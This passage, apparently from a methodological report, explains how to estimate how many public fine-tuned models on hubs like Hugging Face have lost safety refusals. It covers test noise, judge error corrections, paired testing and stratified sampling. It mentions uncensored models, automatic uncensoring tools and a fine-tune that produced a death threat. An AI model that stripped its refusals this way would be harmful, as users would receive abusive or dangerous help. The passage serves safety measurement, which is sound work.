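| Prevalence | | | 25% | 85% |

The same 16 experiments imply a prevalence of 25% on one hub and 85% on the other. The values of p_r are also weakly supported, since each rests on two or four models. Even if the four parents had been a random sample, the Wilson interval shows that a result of four out of four would be compatible with a true rate as low as 51%.

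Nobody has good values of q_r for Hugging Face. A researcher would have to get them mostly from model cards, and about a third of the models in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot had no card. If a third of fine-tunes also had no card, P could lie anywhere in a range about 33 percentage points wide, even if every other card were complete and every p_r were exact. Most cards are far from complete. A card may name the dataset but not the training settings, or describe the dataset only as "custom data".

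It is doubtful that undocumented fine-tunes resemble documented ones, so assuming they do would be a weak basis for narrowing the range. Someone who trained on harmful material has a reason to leave it off the model card, and someone who wrote a careful card may also have trained the model more carefully. Documentation also strongly affected which models Han and Takahashi selected. They needed well-documented models to compare tasks and methods, so a model's chance of selection rose with its card's score. Counting the recipes in their panel would therefore be a poor way to estimate q_r for the hub.

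Roughly one in five fine-tunes started from another fine-tune, so it has been through more than one round of training, perhaps by different people. The experiments above applied only one round to official chat models, so they don't show how much further a second round weakens refusals that the first has already weakened, or whether the order of the rounds matters.

Even if we knew every q_r exactly, p_r would still be uncertain, because makers choose what to upload. Someone might train ten versions of a medical model and publish only the best. If they reject versions that give alarming answers, published models will depart less often than experimental ones made with the same recipe. If they just pick the version that answers the most questions, published models may depart more often. Both of SafeTune's medical fine-tunes refused less than their parents, whereas UltraMedical, a public medical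 model, became safer. The tests and parents were different, so this doesn't prove that makers' choices explain the gap, but it is a reason not to apply experimental rates directly to a hub.

Seth and colleagues are similarly cautious about their advice on repairing models, which they derived only from fine-tunes they had made themselves. They leave open whether it applies to someone else's model that has no training records.

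A random sample of uploads avoids both problems. Each recipe appears roughly in proportion to its share of uploads, and somebody chose to publish each model, so a researcher can estimate P without knowing q_r or p_r. Experiments are then most useful for explaining the departures in the sample, for instance by taking a model that departed and repeating its training with one ingredient changed.

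## How much of a measured change is noise or judge error

Testing whether a fine-tune behaves differently from its parent means comparing two measured rates, and both contain error. A model may answer the same prompt differently next time, and a different set of prompts would give a different rate. The judge, the program that labels each reply as refusal or compliance, also makes mistakes. If few models on a hub have really changed, these errors can produce more apparent changes than fine-tuning does.

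### Repeating the same training and the same test

Fraser and colleagues measured some of this variation by repeating their experiments. They trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two harmless datasets, Dolly and a subset of Alpaca of the same size. They trained each combination five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. In each run, they saved the model after each of five passes over the data. Together with some extra runs described below, this produced 150 saved models.

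Each model then responded to the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, ten in each of 44 categories such as insults, terrorism and unqualified medical advice. The judge was a small language model that the benchmark's makers had trained on 2,640 hand-labelled replies.

The largest difference between seeds was nine percentage points, or about 40 requests. After four passes over Dolly, one version of Llama complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%. If the parent's rate were 65% and the threshold for a departure were ten points, only the second version would count as one.

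For a survey of a hub, though, differences between seeds are not measurement error. Each uploaded model came from one training run, and if that run happened to make it less safe, everyone who downloads it gets the less safe model. Variation between repeated tests of the same model does count as measurement error. Fraser and colleagues also measured this by running the benchmark five times on the same model, and found that results varied more for fine-tunes than for their parents. One Llama fine-tune, given the same hateful request twice, criticised the user the first time and wrote xenophobic remarks the second time.

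Those repeated tests used a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. The Llama fine-tunes complied more often on average at 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral ones showed no clear difference. A survey should therefore test parent and fine-tune at the same temperature, and its prevalence estimate applies only to the settings it used.

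Compliance rose in all four combinations of model and dataset, so chance doesn't explain the overall effect of training. The paper describes both parent models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pretrained versions. If the researchers used those, the rise is not a loss of safety training. In the extra runs, the researchers replaced the answers in the datasets with Llama's own answers to the same questions. Compliance then rose far less, which suggests that the content of the original answers matters more than training itself.

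A compliance rate also doesn't measure how bad the answers are. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through the company's own service, and it complied with fewer requests afterwards. But some of its answers were abusive, including a death threat to a voter, and the researchers saw nothing similar from the original model. A survey that counted only refusals would record this fine-tune as safer than the original model. A compliance rate can also overstate harm. When asked for political insults, a Llama fine-tune wrote a harmless remark about the economy, which the judge labelled as compliance.

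### Replies that make no sense

Some fine-tuned models neither refuse unsafe requests nor comply with them. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models on five harmless datasets and gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. Two of the datasets call for very short answers: one letter for the school science questions in ARC, and true or false for the questions in BoolQ. After this training, some models answered almost everything in the same way. When a user claimed to have murdered a friend and asked how to destroy the evidence, a Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE". Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled the reply unsafe.

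Such labels can change a model's score substantially. Llama Guard labelled 27.0% of the original Qwen3-4B's replies as harmful, and 48.7% after training on ARC. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. When the researchers read replies from a Qwen3-4B model trained on ARC, they found mostly single letters, many of which Llama Guard had labelled unsafe. They concluded that the classifier was mistaking a lack of capability for a lack of safety. Training Qwen3-4B on BoolQ cut the share labelled harmful to 5.2%, but this drop may be no more meaningful than the increases after training on ARC.

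Studies of public models have counted nonsense replies in incompatible ways. Sokhansanj counted them as non-compliance. Lin and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, so "FALSE" counts as an answer. Suppose a parent model complies with 20 of 100 unsafe requests, and a fine-tune complies with 10, refuses 30 and writes nonsense for the other 60. The fine-tune's compliance rate is 10% under Sokhansanj's rule and 70% under Lin's, assuming that all the refusals contain a stock phrase and none of the nonsense does.

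| Nonsense counts as | Fine-tune's compliance rate | Change from parent |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10% | −10 points |
| Nothing (dropped from the test) | 25% | +5 points |
| Compliance | 70% | +50 points |

Suppose a hub has 1,000 fine-tunes, of which 80 have actually departed and another 60 are broken in this way. With a threshold of ten points, prevalence is 8% if nonsense counts as refusal and 14% if it counts as compliance. The 14% figure is too high, because a single letter doesn't help anyone destroy evidence. But counting the broken models as safe assumes that they would also be harmless in the job they were trained for. It would be better to report that 8% departed and that the test didn't work on another 6%.

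Researchers can find the broken models without reading every reply. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how poorly another language model (they used GPT-2, an old one) predicts a text, because garbled replies tend to score high. They also suggest rewriting the unsafe requests in the format of the fine-tune's task, such as multiple choice, which would test the model the way people are likely to use it.

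Two judges can reach opposite conclusions even when the replies are coherent. For Llama-3.2-1B, the share of replies that Llama Guard classified as harmful often fell between the first and fifth pass over the training data, while the share that the SORRY-Bench judge classified as complying with the request rose. Both judges could be right, because a model can respond to an unsafe request with safe information. Before choosing a judge, researchers need to decide whether "unsafe" means producing harmful content or complying with unsafe requests.

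### How closely judges match a human

To compare five possible judges for *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj drew 300 replies at random from the study's results and sorted them by hand into six categories. Each judge then sorted the same replies.

| Judge | Agreed with the author on comply or not | Agreed on the exact category |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.0% | 71.7% |
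| gpt-oss-120B | 94.3% | 82.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 99.3% |

Llama's 68.3% is about what a judge would have scored by labelling every reply as compliance. Going by the study's headline rates, about 68% of all the replies were compliant.

When judging only whether the model complied, GPT-5 disagreed with the author on one reply out of 300. But one person did all the labelling, so the comparison can't show how often two careful people would disagree. Many of the prompts concerned Chinese or European regulation, where disagreement seems likely. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language-model judges are less reliable on subjective criteria and on nuanced or regulated kinds of harm.

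The agreement figures also pool replies from uncensored and unmodified models. A judge could be right 97% of the time overall and still make most of its mistakes on one of the two groups, which would distort any comparison between them.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated comparisons between groups that did not really differ, using judges with various biases and a test that should wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. With one judge whose kappa was 0.81, the test did so about 37% of the time. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers conventionally call 0.81 "almost perfect". The SORRY-Bench judge has the same kappa. Its errors may not be biased in the same way, but its kappa can't rule this out.

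### How noise creates departures

Suppose that the judge is perfect and a fine-tune is exactly as safe as its parent, with both complying with 20% of unsafe requests in the long run. A researcher tests each on a separate random set of 100 prompts. The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is:

√(0.2 × 0.8/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points

A one-sided test at the 5% level flags a fine-tune if its measured rate is more than 1.645 standard errors (9.3 points here) above its parent's. By design, it flags about 50 of every 1,000 unchanged models. If 30 of 1,000 fine-tunes truly had a higher rate than their parents and the test detected them all, it would also flag about 48 of the other 970. The survey's prevalence estimate would then be 7.8%, when the true prevalence is 3%.

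A fixed threshold with no significance test can do better or worse than this, depending on the number of prompts. The next table gives the expected number of false departures among 1,000 unchanged models. The last two columns are for paired tests, explained below, and assume that the parent and fine-tune behave differently on 10% of prompts.

| Threshold | 100 prompts, unpaired | 440 prompts, unpaired | 100 prompts, paired | 440 prompts, paired |
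|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 188 | 32 | 57 | fewer than 1 |
| 10 points | 39 | fewer than 1 | 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 15 points | 4 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

These are averages, and a survey of one model family could be far from them because every fine-tune is compared with the same parent score. Suppose the parent's true rate is 20% but it happens to score 16% on its 100 prompts. With the cutoff of 9.3 points, about 92 of 1,000 unchanged fine-tunes would be flagged as departures. If the parent scored 24%, almost none would. Testing more fine-tunes doesn't reduce the error in the parent's score. Testing the parent on many more prompts does, and it adds little work because the result can be used for every fine-tune in the family.

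### Using the same prompts and repeating them

Some prompts are harder to refuse than others. If parent and fine-tune get different prompts, one may do worse only because its prompts were harder. A paired test gives both models the same prompts and looks at where they differ. Let b be the share of prompts on which only the fine-tune complies, and c the share on which only the parent does. The change in compliance is b − c, and its standard error with n prompts is:

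√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Only prompts on which the two models behave differently count towards b or c. If an unchanged fine-tune differs from its parent on 10 of 100 prompts, five in each direction, the standard error is 3.2 points, compared with 5.7 without pairing. A 5% test still flags 50 of 1,000 unchanged models, because 5% is its set false-positive rate, but pairing lets it detect a change about half as large. With a fixed threshold of ten points, pairing cuts the false departures among those 1,000 models from 39 to one.

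Repeating each prompt helps as well. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in a score into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between repeated answers to the same question

Averaging many answers to each question reduces the noise from variation between answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect a difference of about 11 points. Pairing the two models' results on each question reduces that to eight points, and averaging many answers as well reduces it to between two and four. Wang studied tests of ability, such as coding and maths, and refusals may behave differently. If a model nearly always refuses one request and nearly always answers another, repeating those requests will reduce the noise only slightly.

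Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation between answers, but a model that gives dangerous help one time in five would then appear to refuse every time.

The choice of prompts is a source of error even in a large survey. If all 1,000 fine-tunes answer the same 100 prompts, and those happen to be prompts that fine-tuning rarely affects, every result will be too low and the errors won't average out. One remedy is to test the parent on a large bank of prompts and give each fine-tune its own random selection from the bank. Each fine-tune is still compared with its parent on the same prompts, but an unlucky selection no longer affects every fine-tune.

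### Separating real differences from noise

Researchers should fix the threshold before seeing any results. Moving it by half a point greatly changed the download-weighted share for the 12 popular fine-tunes, so anyone who chose it afterwards could report almost any figure. The threshold should apply to a model's true change, not to statistical significance, because a longer test would find more significant changes even in the same models.

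But nobody observes true changes, and counting the measured changes above a threshold usually gives too high a share when departures are uncommon. Noise spreads the measurements out, and more unchanged models drift above the line than departing models drift below it. A hierarchical model corrects for this by estimating how much of the spread is real. In its simplest form, the measured change D_i for fine-tune i is its true change Δ_i plus an error:

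D_i = Δ_i + error_i

Across models, the true changes have mean μ and variance τ², and the errors have variance s². If the errors don't depend on the true changes, the measured changes have variance τ² + s². The researcher knows s from the number of prompts, and can subtract s² from the variance of the measured changes to estimate τ².

Suppose that measured changes across a hub have a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 8, and that s is 5.7 points, as in the unpaired test above. The variance of the true changes, τ², is then 64 − 32 = 32, so their standard deviation is about 5.7 points. If the measured and true changes are both normally distributed, noise doubles the apparent prevalence of changes above ten points, from 8% to 16%.

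The same model improves the estimate for each fine-tune by pulling it towards the mean:

best estimate of Δ_i = μ + (τ²/(τ² + s²)) × (D_i − μ)

In this example the fraction is one half, so a fine-tune with a measured change of 12 points has a best estimate of 7, below the ten-point threshold. The right way to estimate the share of models above the threshold is to average each model's probability of exceeding it, which again gives 8%. Counting the best estimates above ten points would give only about 2%, because the best estimates vary less than the true changes do.

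Official bodies have begun to recommend statistical models of this kind for AI tests in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses them to divide the variation in benchmark results among its sources. The UK's AI Security Institute has developed HiBayES, a framework for results with several levels, such as repeated answers within questions and questions within subjects. The Institute warns that conventional methods can over- or underestimate what AI models can do.

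Assuming a normal distribution is risky for models on a hub, because most fine-tunes may have hardly changed while a small group of uncensored ones have compliance rates 60 points higher than their parents'. A single bell curve would fit neither group well and could badly misjudge the share of models whose compliance rose by more than ten points. A mixture of two or more curves would suit such data better, and researchers should check that the answer doesn't depend heavily on the shapes they choose.

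### Correcting for wrong labels

Judge errors need a correction of their own, and the standard one comes from medicine. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Here the "patients" are whole fine-tunes, and the "test" is the entire procedure that ends by labelling a fine-tune as departed or not. Its sensitivity is the chance that it flags a fine-tune that has really departed, and its specificity is the chance that it passes one that has not. If the true prevalence is P, the share it flags is:

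observed share = sensitivity × P + (1 − specificity) × (1 − P)

Solving for P gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

P = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a survey flags 12% of fine-tunes, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, then P is 0.07 ÷ 0.85, or 8.2%. Among 1,000 fine-tunes, about 82 have departed, and the procedure correctly flags 74 of them. It also wrongly flags 46 of the other 918, for a total of 120. The correction can cover noise as well as judge error because sensitivity and specificity here describe how whole models are labelled. Even with a perfect judge, the one-sided 5% test would have a specificity of 0.95, since noise alone would lead it to flag 5% of the models that haven't departed.

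Corrections this large or larger occur in practice. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used language models to search 2,977 British police incident logs for signs that someone was vulnerable. Correcting for the models' errors reduced the estimated share of incidents with signs of alcohol dependence from 11.9% to 8.2%, and the share with signs of homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%.

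The corrected figure is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. All the rows below start from the same observed 12%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 11.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 8.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 12.7% |

Specificity matters most because most fine-tunes in this example haven't departed, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false positives. The problem gets worse as departures get rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which the true prevalence is 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false.

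Sensitivity is easy to overestimate if it is measured on known uncensored models, whose compliance has often risen by 50 points or more. The procedure may catch nearly all of these, but it will miss more of the fine-tunes that lost some refusals by accident, because those have usually changed less. If the true sensitivity is 0.60 and not 0.90, the corrected prevalence is 12.7%, so the survey's original 12% was more accurate than the 8.2% calculated with 0.90.

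### When the correction fails

Using a judge's accuracy on single replies to correct a count of models would be a common mistake. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, warns that sensitivity must refer to the same unit as the prevalence. A judge's error rates on replies and on models can differ greatly. Suppose the judge correctly labels 95% of compliant replies and 95% of refusals, for both parent and fine-tune. If both models comply with 20% of requests, both will score 23%, so the judge's errors cancel in the comparison. A true rise of 10 points will appear as 9. Such a judge barely changes the count of fine-tunes that depart from their parent, and a correction that treated 0.95 as the specificity for whole models would remove real departures from that count.

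The mistakes don't cancel if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose it still recognises 95% of the parent's refusals but only 85% of the fine-tune's, perhaps because the fine-tune words them oddly or produces the one-letter replies described above. The parent still scores 23%, but the fine-tune scores 31% even though its behaviour hasn't changed. This eight-point rise comes entirely from judge error, and testing more prompts will only make it look more certain.

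*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme example from real data. Mistral Large judged whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The correction made the error much larger, and its interval excluded the true difference.

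This happened because the judge was far better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The correction formula divides by J, so a low value magnifies any error in the numerator. At J = 0.3, an error of one point in the observed share becomes 3.3 points in the result. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning against shared error rates. In a hub survey, that means checking the judge on replies from parent models and from different kinds of fine-tunes.

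The formula can also give a negative prevalence. If a survey flags only 3% of fine-tunes and specificity is 0.95, the corrected prevalence is −2.4%. This can happen by chance, or because the true specificity is higher than 0.95. Reporting it as zero is reasonable only with an interval that shows how large the true figure could be. Zero flags is also weak evidence of low prevalence if the procedure has low sensitivity.

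### Checking a random subset thoroughly

The safest way to learn the error rates is to take a random subset of the surveyed fine-tunes and test them again far more carefully, with many prompts, repeated answers and human labels. This also makes other corrections possible. Prediction-powered inference, for example, doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity at all. It takes the share that the quick test flags and subtracts the average error found in the subset:

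P = share flagged by the quick test − (share of the subset flagged by the quick test − share of the subset that really departed)

Suppose the quick test flags 12% of all fine-tunes and 12% of the subset, but careful testing shows that only 8% of the subset have departed. The quick test overcounts by 4 percentage points on the subset, so the estimate for all fine-tunes is 12% minus 4 points, or 8%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the quick test more weight the better it matches the careful one.

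Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The next table uses their formulas to show what this would mean for a hub. It assumes that the quick test covers 500 fine-tunes, that careful testing covers another 150 chosen at random, and that the true prevalence and error rates are those of the 8.2% example.

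| Method | Centre of the estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Quick test, uncorrected | 12.0% | ±2.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 8.2% | ±5.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.2% | ±4.6 points |
| Careful tests only | 8.2% | ±4.4 points |
| PPI++ | 8.2% | ±3.4 points |

The uncorrected survey gives the narrowest interval, typically about 9% to 15%, but it is wrong. Two of the three corrections do worse than ignoring the 500 quick tests and using only the 150 careful ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, found something similar with real judges. On a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, a judge was accurate enough.

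Lee and colleagues still prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction when the carefully checked cases are not a random subset and departures are more common among them than in the survey. Prediction-powered inference is biased in that situation, but the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid as long as the error rates are the same in both groups. It therefore suits a team that has to reuse checks from an earlier study, although the sensitivity problem described above makes equal error rates a strong assumption.

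It also lets researchers choose which cases to check. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of checks between the two true labels. With the error rates used here, that means checking about five unchanged fine-tunes for every departed one, because uncertainty about specificity contributes most to the error in the estimate.

Arawjo advises correcting for judge error even when agreement looks good. Arawjo also advises developing the judge's instructions on different data from those used for the correction, because reusing the data makes the judge seem more accurate than it is. A further recommendation is to hand-label at least 30 randomly chosen items in each group under comparison. Treating every fine-tune as its own group would require at least 30,000 hand-labelled replies for 1,000 models. Checking a random subset of whole models is more practical, and it measures errors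 per model, which is the unit used to estimate prevalence.

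## Drawing and weighting a representative sample

No published study appears to have drawn a random sample of public fine-tunes and tested their safety. Lin and colleagues came closest when they drew 12 models at random from each of four groups, but their system had already flagged all the models in those groups as uncensored. Their test could therefore confirm the flags but not estimate how common unsafe behaviour is among public fine-tunes. Han and Takahashi started from a census of small text generators, then picked models by hand from the best documented.

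Random sampling is rare in research on software repositories. Gorostidi, Ait and colleagues (2024), in *On the Creation of Representative Samples of Software Repositories*, cite a review in which only 3.2% of studies used stratified random sampling. It is more common to select the most popular repositories. For example, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) listed all 555,755 models on Hugging Face on 18 March 2024, analysed the 4,023 most downloaded, and reported a 98% confidence level with a 2% margin of error. Those figures would be valid only if the 4,023 models had been drawn at random.

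The statistical methods are decades old and the list of models is public, so a team could run a proper survey now.

### Listing the hub and deciding what belongs

The team first needs a dated list of every model on the hub. Hugging Face's programming interface returns up to 1,000 models at a time with a link to the next batch. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, followed those links on 28 February 2026 and collected 2,669,509 public repositories, nine of them duplicates. The list needs little storage, since the records Laufer and colleagues collected for 1.86 million models took up about 500 megabytes without the model cards. The team should also record the version of each repository it tests, because uploaders can replace the files later.

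The rules for which models count can drastically change a population, as the filters used by Wu and colleagues show. Those filters suited their purpose, which was to study what makes models popular.

| Rule, applied in order | Models left | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Public repositories, without duplicates | 2,669,500 | 100% |
| Created before 1 September 2025 | 1,935,844 | 73% |
| At least 300 mebibytes in size | 967,002 | 36% |
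| At least two likes | 66,909 | 2.5% |

All three filters would distort a safety survey. The date rule would exclude every model made with the automatic uncensoring tool that spread in November 2025. The size rule would exclude many adapters, which are small files. The rule on likes removed 93% of the models that passed the other two, and a survey of the rest would cover only models that someone had noticed and liked.

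For prevalence, the rules should follow from the definition of the population. Typical rules would admit any text generator made by further training a chat model. Tags are enough to decide many cases, but some fine-tunes have no parent tag. Gorostidi and colleagues recommend treating a missing value as a separate category, which works well here. Suppose 50,000 text generators have no recorded parent. The team can draw 200 at random and inspect their files, since a model's settings file sometimes names the parent. If 60 of the 200 are eligible, then about 15,000 of the 50,000 are. The size of the population is then also an estimate, so the team should divide the estimated number of departures by the estimated number of eligible models.

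Gorostidi and colleagues also argue that samples of repositories are inherently robust against selection bias, because researchers can access the whole population, and against measurement bias, because they use no measuring instrument. That may be true for counting a repository's likes, but it's too optimistic for measuring safety, because the instrument is a set of prompts and a fallible judge, and some of the population has been deleted.

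### Repackaged copies

If the team draws repositories at random, a fine-tune with nine repackaged copies has ten chances to enter the sample instead of one. Removing every copy from the list beforehand would solve this, but the team would have to identify copies across the whole hub, including those with missing or wrong tags.

It is easier to draw repositories first and then count copies of only the models drawn. Dividing each model's weight by its number of repositories corrects for the greater chance of drawing a model with many copies. The correction would matter most for makers whose models others often copy, such as the account huihui-ai in the data from 10a Labs.

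### Grouping the models

The team then sorts the eligible models into strata, groups that it samples separately. Stratifying improves precision because the team fixes how much each group contributes, so chance can't produce a sample with too many uncensored models. The remaining sampling error comes only from differences between models within the same stratum, so good strata contain models that behave alike.

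Advertised purpose is an obvious variable to stratify by, because a keyword search separates models with very different compliance rates, even though it is a poor measure of prevalence. Models without a card or useful tags can form their own stratum. Model family is another candidate, because the same training can affect different parent models very differently, as SafeTune's results for code showed. Downloads are worth including if the team also wants the download-weighted figure.

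Stratifying by purpose, model family and download band all at once is usually a mistake. Three purposes, ten families and four download bands make 120 strata, so 300 tests would cover an average of 2.5 models in each. The team needs to test at least two models in a stratum to estimate how much its members vary.

Small strata that matter need more than their proportional share of the tests. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a survey of 116,211 code repositories that took all 2,807 with more than 100 stars (similar to likes) and drew 1,000 from each of three less popular bands. About 81% of the repositories had no stars. A simple random sample of 3,000 would have included about 2,421 of those and only 95 with ten stars or more, too few for a good comparison between popular and obscure projects.

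The same survey made its draw reproducible. The researchers joined each repository's identifier to a published seed, a fixed piece of text, and ran the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random. They sorted each band by those numbers and took the first 1,000. Anyone with the list and the seed can repeat the draw and check that nobody swapped out an inconvenient repository. A team that later finds money for another 100 tests can continue down the list.

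### Weighting the results

After testing each sampled fine-tune beside its parent, the team has to undo the unequal chances of selection. The standard way to do so is the estimator that Horvitz and Thompson published in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952):

estimate of P = (1/N) × the sum, over the sampled models, of Y_i / π_i

As before, Y_i is 1 for a departure and 0 otherwise, and π_i is model i's inclusion probability. A model with a 1-in-900 chance of being drawn counts as 900 models when it is drawn. Over many samples, it would appear in one of every 900 on average, so its average contribution is Y_i. The same holds for every model in the population, so the estimator is unbiased as long as every π_i is known and none is zero. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* points out that the formula reduces to the ordinary sample average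 when every model has the same chance, n/N.

With random draws inside strata, every model in stratum h has the same inclusion probability, n_h/N_h, where n_h is the number tested and N_h the number in the stratum. The estimator then becomes a weighted average of the strata's results:

estimate of P = the sum, over all strata, of (N_h/N) × p_h

Here p_h is the share of tested models in stratum h that depart.

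Suppose a hub hosts 100,000 eligible fine-tunes. Their makers advertise 2% as uncensored and 8% for role-play, and the other 90% are ordinary. A team tests 100 models from each group.

| Stratum | Models | Tested | Departures found | Weight of each | Estimated departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised as uncensored | 2,000 | 100 | 90 | 20 | 1,800 |
| Role-play | 8,000 | 100 | 40 | 80 | 3,200 |
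| Other | 90,000 | 100 | 15 | 900 | 13,500 |
| All | 100,000 | 300 | 145 | | 18,500 |

The pooled share is 145 out of 300, or 48%, but it applies to a population in which a third of all fine-tunes are uncensored, and no hub has that mix. The weighted estimate is 18.5%. Ordinary models make up nearly three quarters of the estimated departures, even though they depart least often.

Weighting changes little when the strata have similar rates of unsafe behaviour. Lin and colleagues' random draws had the same structure as this example, with 12 of 548 directly edited models and 12 of 8,647 compressed ones, so each sampled model would have a weight of about 46 or 721, respectively. But models in the four groups answered similar shares of the harmful prompts, so weighting by group size lowers the average share only from 70% to 69%.

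### Where to spend the tests

The standard error of the stratified estimate is:

√(the sum, over all strata, of (N_h/N)² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h)

Gorostidi and colleagues also multiply each term by (1 − n_h/N_h), because testing a large share of a stratum leaves less uncertainty about the stratum as a whole. That factor is at least 0.95 here, so it makes almost no difference. The standard error is 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 25%.

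Ordinary models account for 98.5% of the variance. One more departure among the ordinary models tested would raise the estimate by 0.9 points, while one more among the uncensored models would raise it by 0.02. The team therefore learned a lot about uncensored models, but this did very little to improve the estimate of P.

Other ways of dividing the same 300 tests give different margins, assuming the true shares are those the team found.

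| Uncensored / role-play / other | 95% margin for P |
|---|---|
| 100 / 100 / 100 | ±6.3 points |
| 50 / 50 / 200 | ±4.6 points |
| 300 drawn at random, without strata | ±4.4 points |
| 6 / 24 / 270 (proportional to size) | ±4.2 points |
| 5 / 32 / 263 (optimal) | ±4.1 points |

Dividing the sample equally among strata is worse than not stratifying at all. The optimal division, usually named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes n_h proportional to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), so it takes more models from strata that are large or whose p_h is close to one half. It requires a guess at each p_h before testing, perhaps from a small pilot. Proportional division, which Gorostidi and colleagues use, needs no such guess and does almost as well.

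But six uncensored models are too few to reveal much about that group. A team that also wants to report on each group could reasonably choose 50, 50 and 200. This widens the margin of error on P by less than half a point compared with the optimum, and gives margins of about 8 points for uncensored models and 14 for role-play. Estimating P to within two points would take about 1,300 tests, even with the optimal division.

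The weights apply to the test's errors as well as to real departures. If the test wrongly flags 5% of unchanged models, about four or five of the 15 departures among ordinary models are false. Each represents 900 models, so together they add about four percentage points to the estimate. Judge error should therefore be corrected within each stratum before weighting. The standard error formula also understates the uncertainty when the sample from a stratum contains no departures. If none of the 100 sampled ordinary models had departed, the formula would put their contribution to the uncertainty at zero, although a true share of 3% would still be plausible.

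To estimate P_D, the share of downloads that go to departing models, the team can instead make each model's inclusion probability proportional to its downloads, π_i = n × d_i/D. Multiplying each result by the model's share of downloads and dividing by its inclusion probability then gives every sampled model the same weight, 1/n, so the plain average of the results estimates P_D. Because no probability can exceed 1, a sample of 100 has to include every model with more than 1% of all downloads, and the team handles those models separately. The same sample can also estimate P, but poorly, because any rarely downloaded model in it would carry a very large weight.

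### Models by the same uploader

So far the team has drawn models one at a time. It might instead pick uploaders first and test several models from each. Or it might pick a few parent models and test several descendants of each, since every additional parent needs its own thorough test. Either plan saves work, but each extra model adds less information if it resembles those already tested.

There is good reason to expect fine-tunes from the same account or the same parent model to resemble each other. People tend to reuse their tools and data. According to 10a Labs, one account, MuXodious, applied the same automatic tool to models from 72 families in 79 days. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same parent had more similar metadata than a parent and its own fine-tune did, though models with similar metadata don't necessarily behave similarly.

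The loss depends on how many models the team tests per uploader, m, and on the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if two models by the same uploader are no more alike than any two models and 1 if they always give the same result. Clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the team tests ten models from each of 30 uploaders, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, so the 300 models carry as much information as about 81 drawn independently. On the invented hub, the margin for an unstratified sample of 300 would grow from 4.4 points to 8.4. Testing two models from each of 150 uploaders would lower the design effect to 1.3, making the sample equivalent to 231 independent models. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for the safety of public fine-tunes, so the 0.3 is only an illustration.

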